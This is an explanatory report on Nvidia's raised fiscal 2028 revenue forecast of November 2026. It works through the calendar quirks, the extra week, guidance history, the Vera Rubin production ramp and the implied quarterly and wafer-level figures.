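# Nvidia's raised fiscal 2028 revenue forecast of November 2026

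## The forecast and the terms needed to read it

Nvidia, a California company, designs the processors that most AI developers use to train and run their models. On November 17, 2026, it reported results for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to the end of January 2028. It now expects revenue to grow about 75% that year, up from the 70% it forecast in August. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, who was also interim chief executive that week, gave the new figure on a conference call with analysts, as Wheatley reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026).

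Growth of 75% in fiscal 2028 would be a slowdown from Nvidia's current pace. Third-quarter revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers, according to Nvidia's results release. The company forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, or between $126.1 billion and $133.9 billion. In fiscal 2026, the last complete year, revenue grew 65% to $215.9 billion. The rate Kress forecasts is therefore between fiscal 2026's and the current year's, but it would apply to revenue that has roughly doubled since fiscal 2026.

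The outlook in the written release, which TechPowerUp reprinted in *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), covers only the fourth quarter and gives a dollar figure and a range. Kress gave the fiscal 2028 forecast on the call as an approximate growth rate, without a dollar figure or a margin of error.

### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and takes its number from the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2028 is thus nearly the same thing as calendar 2027, and a cloud company's spending plan for 2027 lines up with Nvidia's fiscal 2028, give or take a month. The numbering trips people up. TechPowerUp's headline has "Q3 2026" for what Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027, and "earnings" for what is revenue. (Earnings, in the sense of net income, were $65.3 billion.)

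The current fourth quarter also has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, which makes growth from the third quarter look faster than it is. At an unchanged weekly pace, the extra week would lift revenue from $115.8 billion to about $124.7 billion, so only about $5 billion of the forecast $14 billion increase reflects higher weekly sales. The extra week has the opposite effect on growth in fiscal 2028, which has 52 weeks compared with 53 the year before. To grow 75%, Nvidia would have to raise its average weekly sales by about 78%.

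### Guidance and consensus

Guidance is a company's own published forecast of its results. Nvidia has long issued guidance one quarter at a time, and its results have lately exceeded it. In August, Nvidia forecast third-quarter revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%. Actual revenue was more than $5 billion above the top of that range.

That record is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a full-year forecast. When Nvidia gave its August guidance, the third quarter was already a month old, while fiscal 2028 was still five months from starting. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, also told analysts in August that the company had never before guided a year in advance, so there is no earlier annual forecast to check.

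Consensus is the average of outside analysts' estimates, as compiled by a data firm such as LSEG, FactSet or Visible Alpha. Each firm uses a different set of analysts, so their averages differ a little, and news reports often don't name the firm. Wheatley put the consensus at $109.1 billion for third-quarter revenue and $125.1 billion for the fourth quarter. The third-quarter figure is just above Nvidia's own guidance of $108 billion, which is typical, since analysts start from the guidance and add a little. When Nvidia beats consensus, it is therefore largely because its own guidance was cautious.

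Analysts had no guidance for fiscal 2028 until August, and their estimates were far below Nvidia's forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been modeling revenue of about $570 billion, or 44% growth. The 70% growth Nvidia forecast implied roughly $690 billion to $700 billion.

### Where the revenue comes from

Nvidia sorts its revenue into hyperscale, ACIE and edge computing. The first two together make up the data center business.

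Hyperscale means sales to the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. ACIE stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, and covers every other data center customer. Many of these are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI computing. Others are ordinary companies. Government-backed national projects, which Nvidia calls sovereign AI, mostly enter this category through regional neoclouds. Edge computing covers the remaining sales, which are chips for machines outside data centers, though Kress has also used "edge" for small data centers that count as ACIE.

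In the second quarter, which ended in July, hyperscale brought in $49 billion and ACIE $40 billion, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the August 26 call. That left about $7 billion for edge computing, too little to determine whether the forecast comes true. ACIE revenue grew 25% from the previous quarter, compared with 13% for hyperscale. Kress expected ACIE to make up roughly half of the data center business, and hyperscale growth to pick up again from the fourth quarter as more of the newest systems became available.

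Huang relied heavily on this split when analysts asked where the growth would come from, arguing that most people see only the hyperscalers and miss the other half. He has a point, because estimates of Nvidia's sales based on the published budgets of a few large cloud companies leave out many buyers. But the categories record who buys the hardware, which can differ from who uses it. Kress said on the same call that hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. Some ACIE revenue therefore depends indirectly on hyperscaler demand, and a cut in hyperscalers' plans could reduce revenue in both categories.

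### Vera Rubin

Most of the growth in fiscal 2028 has to come from Vera Rubin, the data center platform that Nvidia began shipping in August 2026. It succeeds Blackwell, whose later version is Blackwell Ultra. The new platform combines Vera, a general-purpose processor (CPU), with Rubin, the main AI chip (GPU). Nvidia sells them mainly as complete racks. The standard rack, the NVL72, links 72 Rubin chips so closely that software can treat them as one large machine. Nvidia also supplies networking equipment for the racks, and customers who need very fast responses can add another type of chip that Nvidia developed through a partnership with the startup Groq.

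Selling so much of the system lets Nvidia's revenue grow faster than its customers' capacity. Nvidia measures its opportunity in revenue per gigawatt, a gigawatt being the power supply of a very large data center campus. On the August call, Kress put the figure at roughly $18 billion for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, then $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. If those numbers hold, a customer that builds as much capacity as last year but fills it with Vera Rubin instead of Blackwell pays Nvidia 60% more. Part of the forecast growth therefore requires no extra electricity, though customers must still find the money.

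### The August forecast

Kress opened the August 26 call with the 70% figure and immediately added, "This is a supply-constrained outlook." The figure reflected how much Nvidia thought it could get made, which was less than customers wanted. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. She also excluded any sales of data center AI chips to China, so the forecast does not depend on export licenses there.

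Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year". Analysts from Morgan Stanley, Melius Research and Goldman Sachs each described this to Huang as 100% growth in demand, and he answered all three without correcting them. So the claim is that customers' plans would double Nvidia's revenue, and that supply would allow growth of 70%. Read literally, Kress's words would mean a growth rate of about 200%, since Nvidia was already growing at about 100%.

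The 70% figure is more trustworthy than the percentage based on customers' forecasts. A customer's forecast is not an order, and in a shortage buyers have reason to ask for more than they need to get a decent share. Kress based her confidence in the 70% on components and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia had already promised to buy, and Huang said the company had supply for slightly more than that. But when Goldman Sachs analyst James Schneider asked him to rank the bottlenecks, from data center power to memory and chip production, Huang declined to single one out and said the whole supply chain was under strain, so outsiders still have to guess which part would have to improve for the forecast to rise.

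Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why Nvidia was giving guidance a full year ahead. Huang gave two reasons. One was visibility, meaning that Nvidia now knows earlier where its systems will go. Customers now have to secure land, power and a building shell before they can install computers, often two or three years ahead. Nvidia takes part in that planning, much as it has long worked with memory makers at the other end of the supply chain.

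His other reason was that customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing large resources and should work from the same information. Huang told analysts that he had described exactly the same needs to suppliers, and that he would need the whole supply chain's help to do better. By publishing a forecast of 70%, Nvidia is also asking suppliers for capacity. Suppliers who believe the forecast will build more, which makes it easier to meet, so Nvidia has a motive to sound confident.

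### What changed in November

In November Kress raised the forecast and said it now also considers data center readiness, the durability of demand and customers' access to capital. Readiness means whether customers' buildings will be finished, with power and cooling, when the racks arrive. Durability means whether customers will keep wanting so much computing through the year. Access to capital means whether they can raise the money, which matters most for the AI labs and neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's own credit.

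All three conditions concern the buyers. The August wording described production as the limit, which suggested that revenue would rise if suppliers delivered more. Under the November wording, Nvidia could receive every chip it ordered and still miss the forecast because a site had no power or a customer's lender backed out.

These worries had all come up before. Huang had talked in August about the long wait for land and power, and Kress had said the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. At that point, though, neither presented these problems as limits on the forecast. Kress treated the labs' finances as a problem Nvidia was helping to solve through investments and credit support.

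Most likely, supply remains the nearest limit, and Nvidia has now told investors which other limits it checked. Companies seldom raise a forecast by five points while losing faith in their customers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) also reports that Kress said on the November call that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Two weeks later, she said that demand still exceeded supply. The change could still be a warning, and outsiders can test Nvidia's own checks only in part.

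### The leadership change and the late filing

Nvidia raised the forecast in the middle of a crisis at the top, and the order of events matters for judging it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 26 | Nvidia forecasts 70% growth for fiscal 2028, with Huang as chief executive |
| October 25 | The third quarter ends |
| November 12 | Huang resigns; Kress becomes interim chief executive and stays on as finance chief |
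| November 17 | Kress raises the forecast to 75%; Nvidia delays its Form 10-Q |
| November 22–23 | The board reinstates Huang and announces it the next day |
| December 1 | Kress reaffirms 75% at a UBS technology conference |

Huang left over personal conduct that the board considered inconsistent with company standards. Kerravala pointed out that the third quarter had closed before Huang left, so its results could not show whether Nvidia would manage without him. The forecast was the first real evidence on that question, and Nvidia raised it. Kerravala concluded that the company had shown it could carry out its plans without its founder, but left open who would set its long-term direction. Carrying out existing plans matters far more for fiscal 2028, because that year's products, Vera Rubin and its successor Vera Rubin Ultra, were already on the roadmap and Nvidia had already signed supply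 contracts.

Nvidia badly needed good news, with its shares down by more than a third in a month, which is a reason to give the November raise less weight than if it had come in a quiet week. But the finance chief who announced it had also presented the original 70%, and she stood by the new figure once the immediate pressure had eased. On December 1, with Huang back, she repeated the forecast of about 75% and said that "everything is completely still intact", as reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). She said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. She also pointed out that the 75% applies to a higher fiscal 2027 base than the 70% did, so the dollar increase is larger than the five-point difference suggests.

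On November 17 the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but five days later it brought him back. An independent investigation continues.

The late Form 10-Q is a more practical problem for anyone checking the forecast. American listed companies must file this quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. It contains full financial statements and notes on commitments, guarantees and large customers, in far more detail than a press release. Nvidia usually files it on the day it announces results, but this time it promised the report in "the coming weeks", according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). On December 1 Kress said it was nearly complete and that she expected it soon.

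## How to turn the growth rate into dollars and quarterly sales

Kress gave a growth rate, so the dollar figure depends on how fiscal 2027 ends, and in early December that year still had eight weeks to run. Revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter and $96.2 billion in the second, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the written notes that Kress publishes with each set of results. The third quarter brought in $115.8 billion, and Nvidia forecasts $130 billion for the fourth. In billions of dollars:

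81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130.0 = 423.6

423.6 × 1.75 = 741.3

The forecast therefore implies revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, up from about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, an increase of about $318 billion. Revenue grew by $85 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*, and will have grown by $208 billion in fiscal 2027 if the fourth quarter comes in as forecast. So the growth rate would fall in fiscal 2028, but the increase in dollars would be about 50% larger than in fiscal 2027.

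Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast has a margin of error of plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion. Multiplied by 1.75, that becomes $6.8 billion, which gives a range of about $735 billion to $748 billion for fiscal 2028. Because the growth forecast is "about" 75%, it adds a similar amount of uncertainty. Each percentage point of growth is worth $4.2 billion, so growth of 74% to 76% would give $737 billion to $746 billion.

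These ranges are narrow because Nvidia has already reported more than two-thirds of its fiscal 2027 revenue. They measure only how precisely an outsider can convert the forecast into dollars, so a narrow range doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true.

### How much of the increase since August is new

Part of the increase comes from the larger fiscal 2027 base that Kress mentioned on December 1. To measure that part, we need an estimate of the base as of August, when Nvidia had issued guidance of $108 billion for the third quarter but none for the fourth. Wheatley reported a fourth-quarter consensus of $125.1 billion, without naming the data firm. If we use that figure, fiscal 2027 revenue comes to about $411 billion, and 70% growth brings fiscal 2028 revenue to about $699 billion.

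The implied fiscal 2028 figure has risen by about $43 billion. The fiscal 2027 base grew by $12.7 billion, which adds $22 billion to fiscal 2028 at the old growth rate. The five extra percentage points of growth, applied to the new base, add the other $21 billion.

This August base is a reconstruction. The $125.1 billion is a November estimate, from just before the results, and nobody outside Nvidia knows what the company itself expected for the fourth quarter when it first said 70%. Other assumptions give a different split:

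| Assumed August base for fiscal 2027 | Base | With 70% growth | Rise to $741 billion | From larger base | From five extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average at the time | $396 billion | $673 billion | $68 billion | $47 billion | $21 billion |
| Third-quarter guidance and November consensus | $411 billion | $699 billion | $43 billion | $22 billion | $21 billion |
| Third-quarter result and current fourth-quarter guidance | $424 billion | $720 billion | $21 billion | none | $21 billion |

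Vance (2026), in *Nvidia projects $673 billion in sales as AI demand widens*, calculated the $673 billion by applying the growth rate to that week's Wall Street consensus of $396 billion for fiscal 2027. That consensus was probably out of date. Nvidia had already reported $178 billion for the first half and forecast $108 billion for the third quarter, which left only $110 billion for the fourth, hardly more than in the third. Analysts' third-quarter estimates had also been too low. Visible Alpha's consensus was $105.4 billion before Nvidia issued its guidance (S&P Global, 2026).

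The last row of the table assumes that Nvidia already expected in August the results and forecast it gave in November. This isn't far-fetched, since Nvidia tends to forecast low, and it would mean that only the five points are new. The middle row is the most sensible estimate for an outsider. Oreskovic wrote that Nvidia had raised the target by "tens of billions of dollars", which is true under all of these assumptions.

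### The extra week

Nvidia's financial year always ends on a Sunday and usually lasts 52 weeks, or 364 days. Because that is shorter than a calendar year, Nvidia adds a 53rd week every five or six years. The next one falls in the current quarter, which runs from October 26, 2026 to January 31, 2027.

Dividing $130 billion by 14 weeks and multiplying by 13 gives $120.7 billion, which can be compared with the 13-week quarters around it. On that basis, Nvidia's guidance implies growth of about 4% from the third quarter, compared with 12% before the adjustment. Even 12% would be a clear slowdown, since revenue rose 18% in the second quarter and 20% in the third.

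Scaling by weeks is rough because weeks differ. Nvidia sells expensive racks in large batches, and a few big deliveries can fall on either side of a quarter's end. While production is rising, the last weeks of a quarter should also bring in more than the first, so the extra week could be worth more than a fourteenth of the total. But if suppliers deliver a fixed number of some scarce part for the quarter, an extra week adds little. The outlook that TechPowerUp reprinted mentions the additional week but gives no dollar value for it. Counting it as an average week, which gives the 4% figure, is closer to how a factory works than counting it as worth nothing, which gives the 12% figure.

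### The quarterly path to $741 billion

An annual total is hard to check until the year is over. A quarterly path gives earlier warning. Suppose revenue grows at the same rate in each quarter of fiscal 2028. If B is revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 and g is one plus the quarterly growth rate, then

B × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 741

With B at $130 billion, the required growth is 14.7% a quarter. With B at the 13-week figure of $120.7 billion, it is about 18%. The second rate is better to use because every quarter of fiscal 2028 has 13 weeks.

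A third method is to increase the revenue of each quarter of fiscal 2027 by 75%. Only the fourth quarter contains the extra week, so this avoids most of the problem that week causes.

| Quarter of fiscal 2028 | 15% a quarter from $130 billion | 18% a quarter from $120.7 billion | 75% above the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (February–April 2027) | $149 billion | $142 billion | $143 billion |
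| Second (May–July) | $171 billion | $168 billion | $168 billion |
| Third (August–October) | $196 billion | $198 billion | $203 billion |
| Fourth (November–January 2028) | $225 billion | $233 billion | $228 billion |

The last two columns nearly agree for the first half of the year, which is a reason to trust them more than the first column. In all three, Nvidia's sales in the final quarter are about twice those in the quarter it just reported.

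To meet the forecast, Nvidia's revenue would have to grow 18% a quarter for four more quarters, close to its pace over the last five. Revenue rose 22% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, and then 20%, 20%, 18% and 20% in the next four quarters.

On the 18% path, Nvidia would have to add about $22 billion in quarterly revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, then $25 billion, $30 billion and $35 billion in the following quarters. Its largest quarterly increase so far was $19.6 billion, in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia's sales are limited by how much its suppliers can deliver, so the dollar increases are a harder test than the percentage rate. Higher prices could cover some of the increase, in which case Nvidia would need fewer additional systems than these figures suggest.

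Small changes in the quarterly rate add up to a lot over a year. Starting from the 13-week figure:

| Steady growth per quarter | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Growth over fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $483 billion | 14% |
| 5% | $546 billion | 29% |
| 10% | $616 billion | 45% |
| 15% | $693 billion | 64% |
| 18% | $743 billion | 75% |
| 20% | $778 billion | 84% |

If weekly sales stayed at the level Nvidia expects this winter, fiscal 2028 revenue would still grow 14%, because the early quarters of fiscal 2027 were much smaller. Any growth above 14% would have to come from weekly sales rising further during fiscal 2028.

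On the 18% path, 58% of the year's revenue comes in the second half, and a slow start is hard to make up. If growth were 10% in each of the first two quarters, Nvidia would need about 35% in each of the last two to reach $741 billion, far more than it achieved in any of the past five quarters.

The extra week will also distort the comparison between the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which has 13 weeks, and the quarter before, which has 14. If weekly sales were flat, quarterly revenue would fall 7%. First-quarter revenue of $142 billion would be on track, yet less than 10% above the $130 billion forecast for the previous quarter. A sudden slowdown reported next spring may therefore reflect the shorter quarter.

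### Nvidia's record against its own guidance

Nvidia's quarterly guidance has been reliably too low. Three recent quarters give an idea of the margin:

| Quarter | Guidance | Result | Result above midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, fiscal 2026 | $65.0 billion ±2% | $68.1 billion | 4.8% |
| First, fiscal 2027 | $78.0 billion ±2% | $81.6 billion | 4.6% |
| Third, fiscal 2027 | $108.0 billion ±2% | $115.8 billion | 7.3% |

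Each result was above the top of the range. The sample is only three quarters, all from a boom in which demand exceeded supply, so it can't show how Nvidia would forecast in a downturn.

For the current quarter, Nvidia widened the range around its revenue forecast to plus or minus 3% and did not explain why in its written outlook. The extra week, the new Vera Rubin production lines and the management upheaval could each explain it. The day before the results, Gene Munster, co-founder of Deepwater Asset Management, suggested that Nvidia might issue no quarterly guidance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026).

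If Nvidia beats its fourth-quarter midpoint by the same 5% to 7%, revenue will be about $136 billion to $139 billion. Adjusted to 13 weeks, that would be growth of 9% to 12% from the third quarter, well above the 4% at the midpoint but well below the 18% to 22% of the previous five quarters. Fiscal 2028 would then need growth of 15% to 17% a quarter, depending on whether Nvidia keeps to the forecast's growth percentage or its dollar total. So even allowing for Nvidia's usual caution, sales growth would have to speed up again after this winter to meet the forecast.

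The quarterly record doesn't justify adding the same 5% to 7% to the $741 billion. When Nvidia issues quarterly guidance, it has firm orders, finished goods in stock and parts on the way, so it can be wrong about little more than the timing of deliveries. For the last quarter of fiscal 2028, it has to predict production, construction progress and customers' finances more than a year ahead. Errors also compound from quarter to quarter. If revenue grew 17% each quarter instead of 18%, annual revenue would be about $17 billion lower, and annual growth would be 71%.

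Nvidia has raised its year-ahead forecast once since August, which fits its habit of starting low, but revenue could still miss the new forecast. The company's quarterly guidance is cautious, so Kress may also have set the 75% growth forecast below what she expects, though how far below is a guess.

### What a beat or a miss in the fourth quarter would change

The fourth-quarter result will be the first hard evidence on the $741 billion figure, because it will complete fiscal 2027 revenue, the base for the growth rate. If Nvidia keeps its 75% growth forecast, each additional $1 billion in the fourth quarter adds $1.75 billion to fiscal 2028 revenue. If Nvidia based the forecast on a fixed amount of supply, the dollar total will stay the same and the growth rate will change.

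| Fourth-quarter revenue | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 at 75% growth | Growth needed for $741 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $123.5 billion (5% below midpoint) | $417 billion | $730 billion | 77.7% |
| $126.1 billion (bottom of range) | $420 billion | $735 billion | 76.6% |
| $130.0 billion (midpoint) | $424 billion | $741 billion | 75.0% |
| $133.9 billion (top of range) | $428 billion | $748 billion | 73.4% |
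| $136.5 billion (5% above midpoint) | $430 billion | $753 billion | 72.4% |
| $139.4 billion (as far above as last quarter) | $433 billion | $758 billion | 71.2% |

A beat is usually good news, but in a shortage it can reduce later sales. A rack that ships in late January instead of early February adds to fiscal 2027 revenue and takes the same amount away from fiscal 2028. This raises the base and makes 75% growth harder to reach. A miss can have the opposite effect. If $5 billion of systems slipped from January into February because a customer's building was late, 75% growth would give a lower fiscal 2028 total, but Nvidia would start the year with an extra $5 billion of sales almost certain. A miss caused by missing parts or canceled orders would be much worse because it would cast doubt on the growth rate as well as the base.

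Nvidia already faced this choice once, when third-quarter revenue came in $7.8 billion above the midpoint. It raised its growth percentage for fiscal 2028 rather than keeping the dollar figure and letting the percentage fall. This suggests that the additional sales reflected more supply and not just earlier deliveries.

The next test comes early in 2027, when Nvidia reports fourth-quarter results and issues guidance for the first quarter of fiscal 2028. On the 18% path, first-quarter revenue would be about $142 billion. Nvidia tends to guide 5% to 7% below what it delivers, so a midpoint of about $133 billion to $136 billion would be consistent with the annual forecast. Guidance below $130 billion would mean that Nvidia was counting on a very strong second half.

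## How to check whether enough Vera Rubin systems can be built

For Nvidia's quarterly revenue to reach about $233 billion by the end of fiscal 2028, most of it has to come from Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Nvidia designs the chips and systems but owns none of the main factories, so the forecast depends on how quickly other companies can expand. In late 2025 Huang said Nvidia had coordinated for years with its chipmaking, memory, packaging and assembly partners, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. That planning has helped but didn't prevent the shortage Kress described in August.

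### From wafer to working rack

Production starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, which makes the Rubin and Vera chips on 300-millimeter silicon wafers using its 3-nanometer process. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. Large dies are expensive because a single flaw can ruin one. Nvidia's supply depends on how many 3-nanometer wafers TSMC allots to it and what share of the dies work. Apple and AMD buy from the same production lines. A new chip plant takes years to build, so TSMC can increase its 2027 output mainly by adding machines to existing buildings and converting older lines.

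The next step is advanced packaging, for which TSMC mainly uses a process called CoWoS. TSMC mounts the two dies and their stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base, then attaches the base to a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. Failures at this stage are expensive because a bad joint can ruin dies and memory that have already passed their own tests. Output depends on the number of packaging lines and the supply of memory and substrates. Nvidia has added suppliers of substrates and packaging, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the November call. Kress gave additional supply as a reason for raising the forecast.

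The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then put the packaged chips on boards, the boards in trays and the trays in racks. Besides its 72 GPUs, an NVL72 holds 36 Vera CPUs, switches, power supplies and cooling equipment, and one missing part can delay a rack worth millions of dollars. Assemblers can add floor space faster than TSMC can add cleanrooms. They also have experience, since Vera Rubin is the third generation of NVL72 racks.

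The chips are liquid-cooled, so the assembler has to check every rack for leaks before running it under load. Running racks under load takes a lot of electricity. Kress said in August that a planned site in Ohio would support 4.25 gigawatts, or about 1.5 million GPUs per generation of equipment. That is roughly 200 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, including the building's cooling. An assembler testing 100 racks at once would need about 20 megawatts, as much as a small data center.

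The customer then connects the rack to power, coolant and its network, and tests it again. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. This is good evidence that the racks work, though it comes from the most experienced buyers.

Nvidia can sometimes record revenue before that last step, because it sells many of its boards and components to assemblers and distributors, who then sell finished systems. A problem in rack assembly can therefore cause parts to build up in the assemblers' inventories for some time before it reduces Nvidia's sales.

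A leading-edge wafer spends three months or more in the chip plant. If packaging, assembly, testing and shipping take another three months, which is a rough assumption, a wafer has to start by about July 2027 to count toward fiscal 2028. Capacity that TSMC adds after summer 2027 will come too late.

### The first quarter of shipments

In August, Kress expected Vera Rubin to make up about 20% of data center revenue in the third quarter, or about $20 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). Actual Vera Rubin revenue was just under $20 billion, between 18% and 19% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, called it a record debut.

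Vera Rubin met its dollar target but fell slightly short of its percentage target because older products sold better than expected. Nvidia's August guidance implied about $80 billion of other data center sales, and actual sales were about $88 billion. Nearly all of the third-quarter beat came from Blackwell and other existing products. Vera Rubin's revenue was on target, although the summary in 东方财富网 describes the ramp as better than expected.

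The comparison with the second quarter is more favorable. Data center revenue was $89 billion that quarter, almost none of it from Vera Rubin. Sales of everything else barely changed in the third quarter, so Vera Rubin supplied nearly all of the growth, and Blackwell orders did not collapse early.

Hyperscale growth picked up a quarter earlier than Kress had expected, so some of the supply seems to have arrived earlier too. Hyperscale revenue rose 23% to $60.1 billion and ACIE revenue 18% to $47.5 billion, based on the segment figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Kress attributed the hyperscale increase to Vera Rubin and continued strength in Blackwell.

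Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin ramp the fastest product ramp in its history, which is true in dollars. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first big quarter, which ended in January 2025, but Nvidia was much smaller then, and that was 31% of data center revenue. One quarter later, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center computing revenue, which excludes networking. Vera Rubin has started from a lower share and has far more revenue to replace.

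There is little other evidence on the ramp. Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). It named five companies with working racks: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius. That list doesn't help measure volume, because Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* (2026) had already named the same five at the end of August, when the systems had barely begun to ship.

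### What the next five quarters require

Nvidia's written outlook for the fourth quarter covers the whole company, so outsiders have to estimate Vera Rubin's part. Of the $130 billion forecast, about $121 billion should come from data centers. If revenue from other data center products stays at $88 billion, Vera Rubin brings in about $33 billion, or 28% of data center revenue. If those products keep their weekly pace through the quarter's extra week, they bring in about $95 billion and Vera Rubin's share is 22%. If their revenue falls by a tenth, its share is about 35%. Any share in this range would be consistent with the guidance.

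The table below starts with the path of 18% quarterly growth for fiscal 2028 and subtracts $9 billion to $10 billion a quarter for edge computing. Vera Rubin revenue, including the later Vera Rubin Ultra, is assumed to grow 58% each quarter, and Blackwell and other products make up the rest.

| Quarter | Data center revenue | Vera Rubin | Blackwell and other | Vera Rubin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
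| Third, fiscal 2027 (actual) | $108 billion | $20 billion | $88 billion | 19% |
| Fourth, fiscal 2027 | $121 billion | $32 billion | $89 billion | 26% |
| First, fiscal 2028 | $133 billion | $50 billion | $83 billion | 38% |
| Second | $159 billion | $80 billion | $79 billion | 50% |
| Third | $188 billion | $126 billion | $62 billion | 67% |
| Fourth | $223 billion | $200 billion | $23 billion | 90% |

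On this path, Vera Rubin revenue grows tenfold in five quarters. Much of that growth would come from assemblers and TSMC switching lines from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, which is easier than building new lines. The path also depends on customers continuing to buy about $80 billion of Blackwell a quarter until the middle of 2027. If they wait for Vera Rubin instead, its production has to rise faster than in the table.

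### The rumored delay of the next rack

The most prominent report of a delay concerns Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, which has 144 GPUs instead of 72. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin and Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but that Huang did not address rumors that Kyber NVL144 racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. In November Nvidia still planned to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027. Kyber could be delayed without delaying that release if the Ultra chips first ship in a rack like the current one.

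A Kyber delay would probably do little harm to the fiscal 2028 forecast. Huang told analysts in August that the vast majority of data centers would use the NVL72. Staying with the NVL72 longer would also remove one risk, because assemblers wouldn't have to learn a new design in the year Nvidia needs the largest volumes. The harm would be greater if customers had planned buildings around Kyber or postponed orders to get it.

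Chips can be "in production" months before customers receive racks. S&P Global (2026) described Vera Rubin as already in production in January, but production shipments began only in August. If Nvidia announces next summer that Vera Rubin Ultra is in production, that alone won't mean much for fiscal 2028 revenue.

### From packaged wafers to revenue

TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation, but neither it nor Nvidia says how many wafers it packages for Nvidia. The figures that circulate are estimates by research firms and bank analysts. To use them, we need a conversion from wafers into revenue, such as this one:

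| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged wafers | 10,000 | Round number chosen for the example |
| GPU packages that fit on one wafer | 14 | Assumes each takes up 52 by 66 millimeters, four times the largest area a lithography machine exposes at once |
| Working GPUs per wafer | 12 | Assumes two in 14 fail in packaging or testing |
| Working GPUs | 120,000 | 10,000 × 12 |
| NVL72 racks | 1,667 | Assumes all the GPUs go into these racks |
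| Revenue per GPU | $113,000 | $40 billion per gigawatt × 4.25 gigawatts ÷ 1.5 million GPUs |
| Nvidia revenue | $13.6 billion | 120,000 × $113,000 |

Estimating the revenue per GPU is the weakest step. Both inputs come from Kress's remarks in FactSet's transcript, but she didn't present them as a pair. The transcript also has a stray dollar sign before the GPU count. The $40 billion per gigawatt figure is for Vera Rubin, but the Ohio site opens in fiscal 2029 and may get a later generation. The result is also much higher than the price of a chip because it includes each GPU's share of the CPUs, networking and other equipment.

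With these assumptions, the nearly $20 billion of third-quarter Vera Rubin revenue corresponds to about 176,000 GPUs, 2,450 racks and 15,000 packaged wafers. By comparison, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter, although some of them may be Blackwell.

The table of quarterly revenue above includes about $703 billion of data center sales in fiscal 2028. If all of it came from Vera Rubin, Nvidia would need 6.2 million GPUs, or about 86,000 racks. TSMC and any other packaging companies would have to package about 517,000 wafers, an average of 43,000 a month. Blackwell brings in less revenue per chip, so including Blackwell sales would probably raise the number of wafers.

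Reasonable changes to the assumptions move the result a lot:

| Assumptions | Packaged wafers needed per month |
|---|---|
| $113,000 per GPU, 12 working GPUs per wafer | 43,000 |
| $113,000 per GPU, 10 per wafer | 52,000 |
| $91,000 per GPU, 12 per wafer | 54,000 |
| $91,000 per GPU, 10 per wafer | 65,000 |

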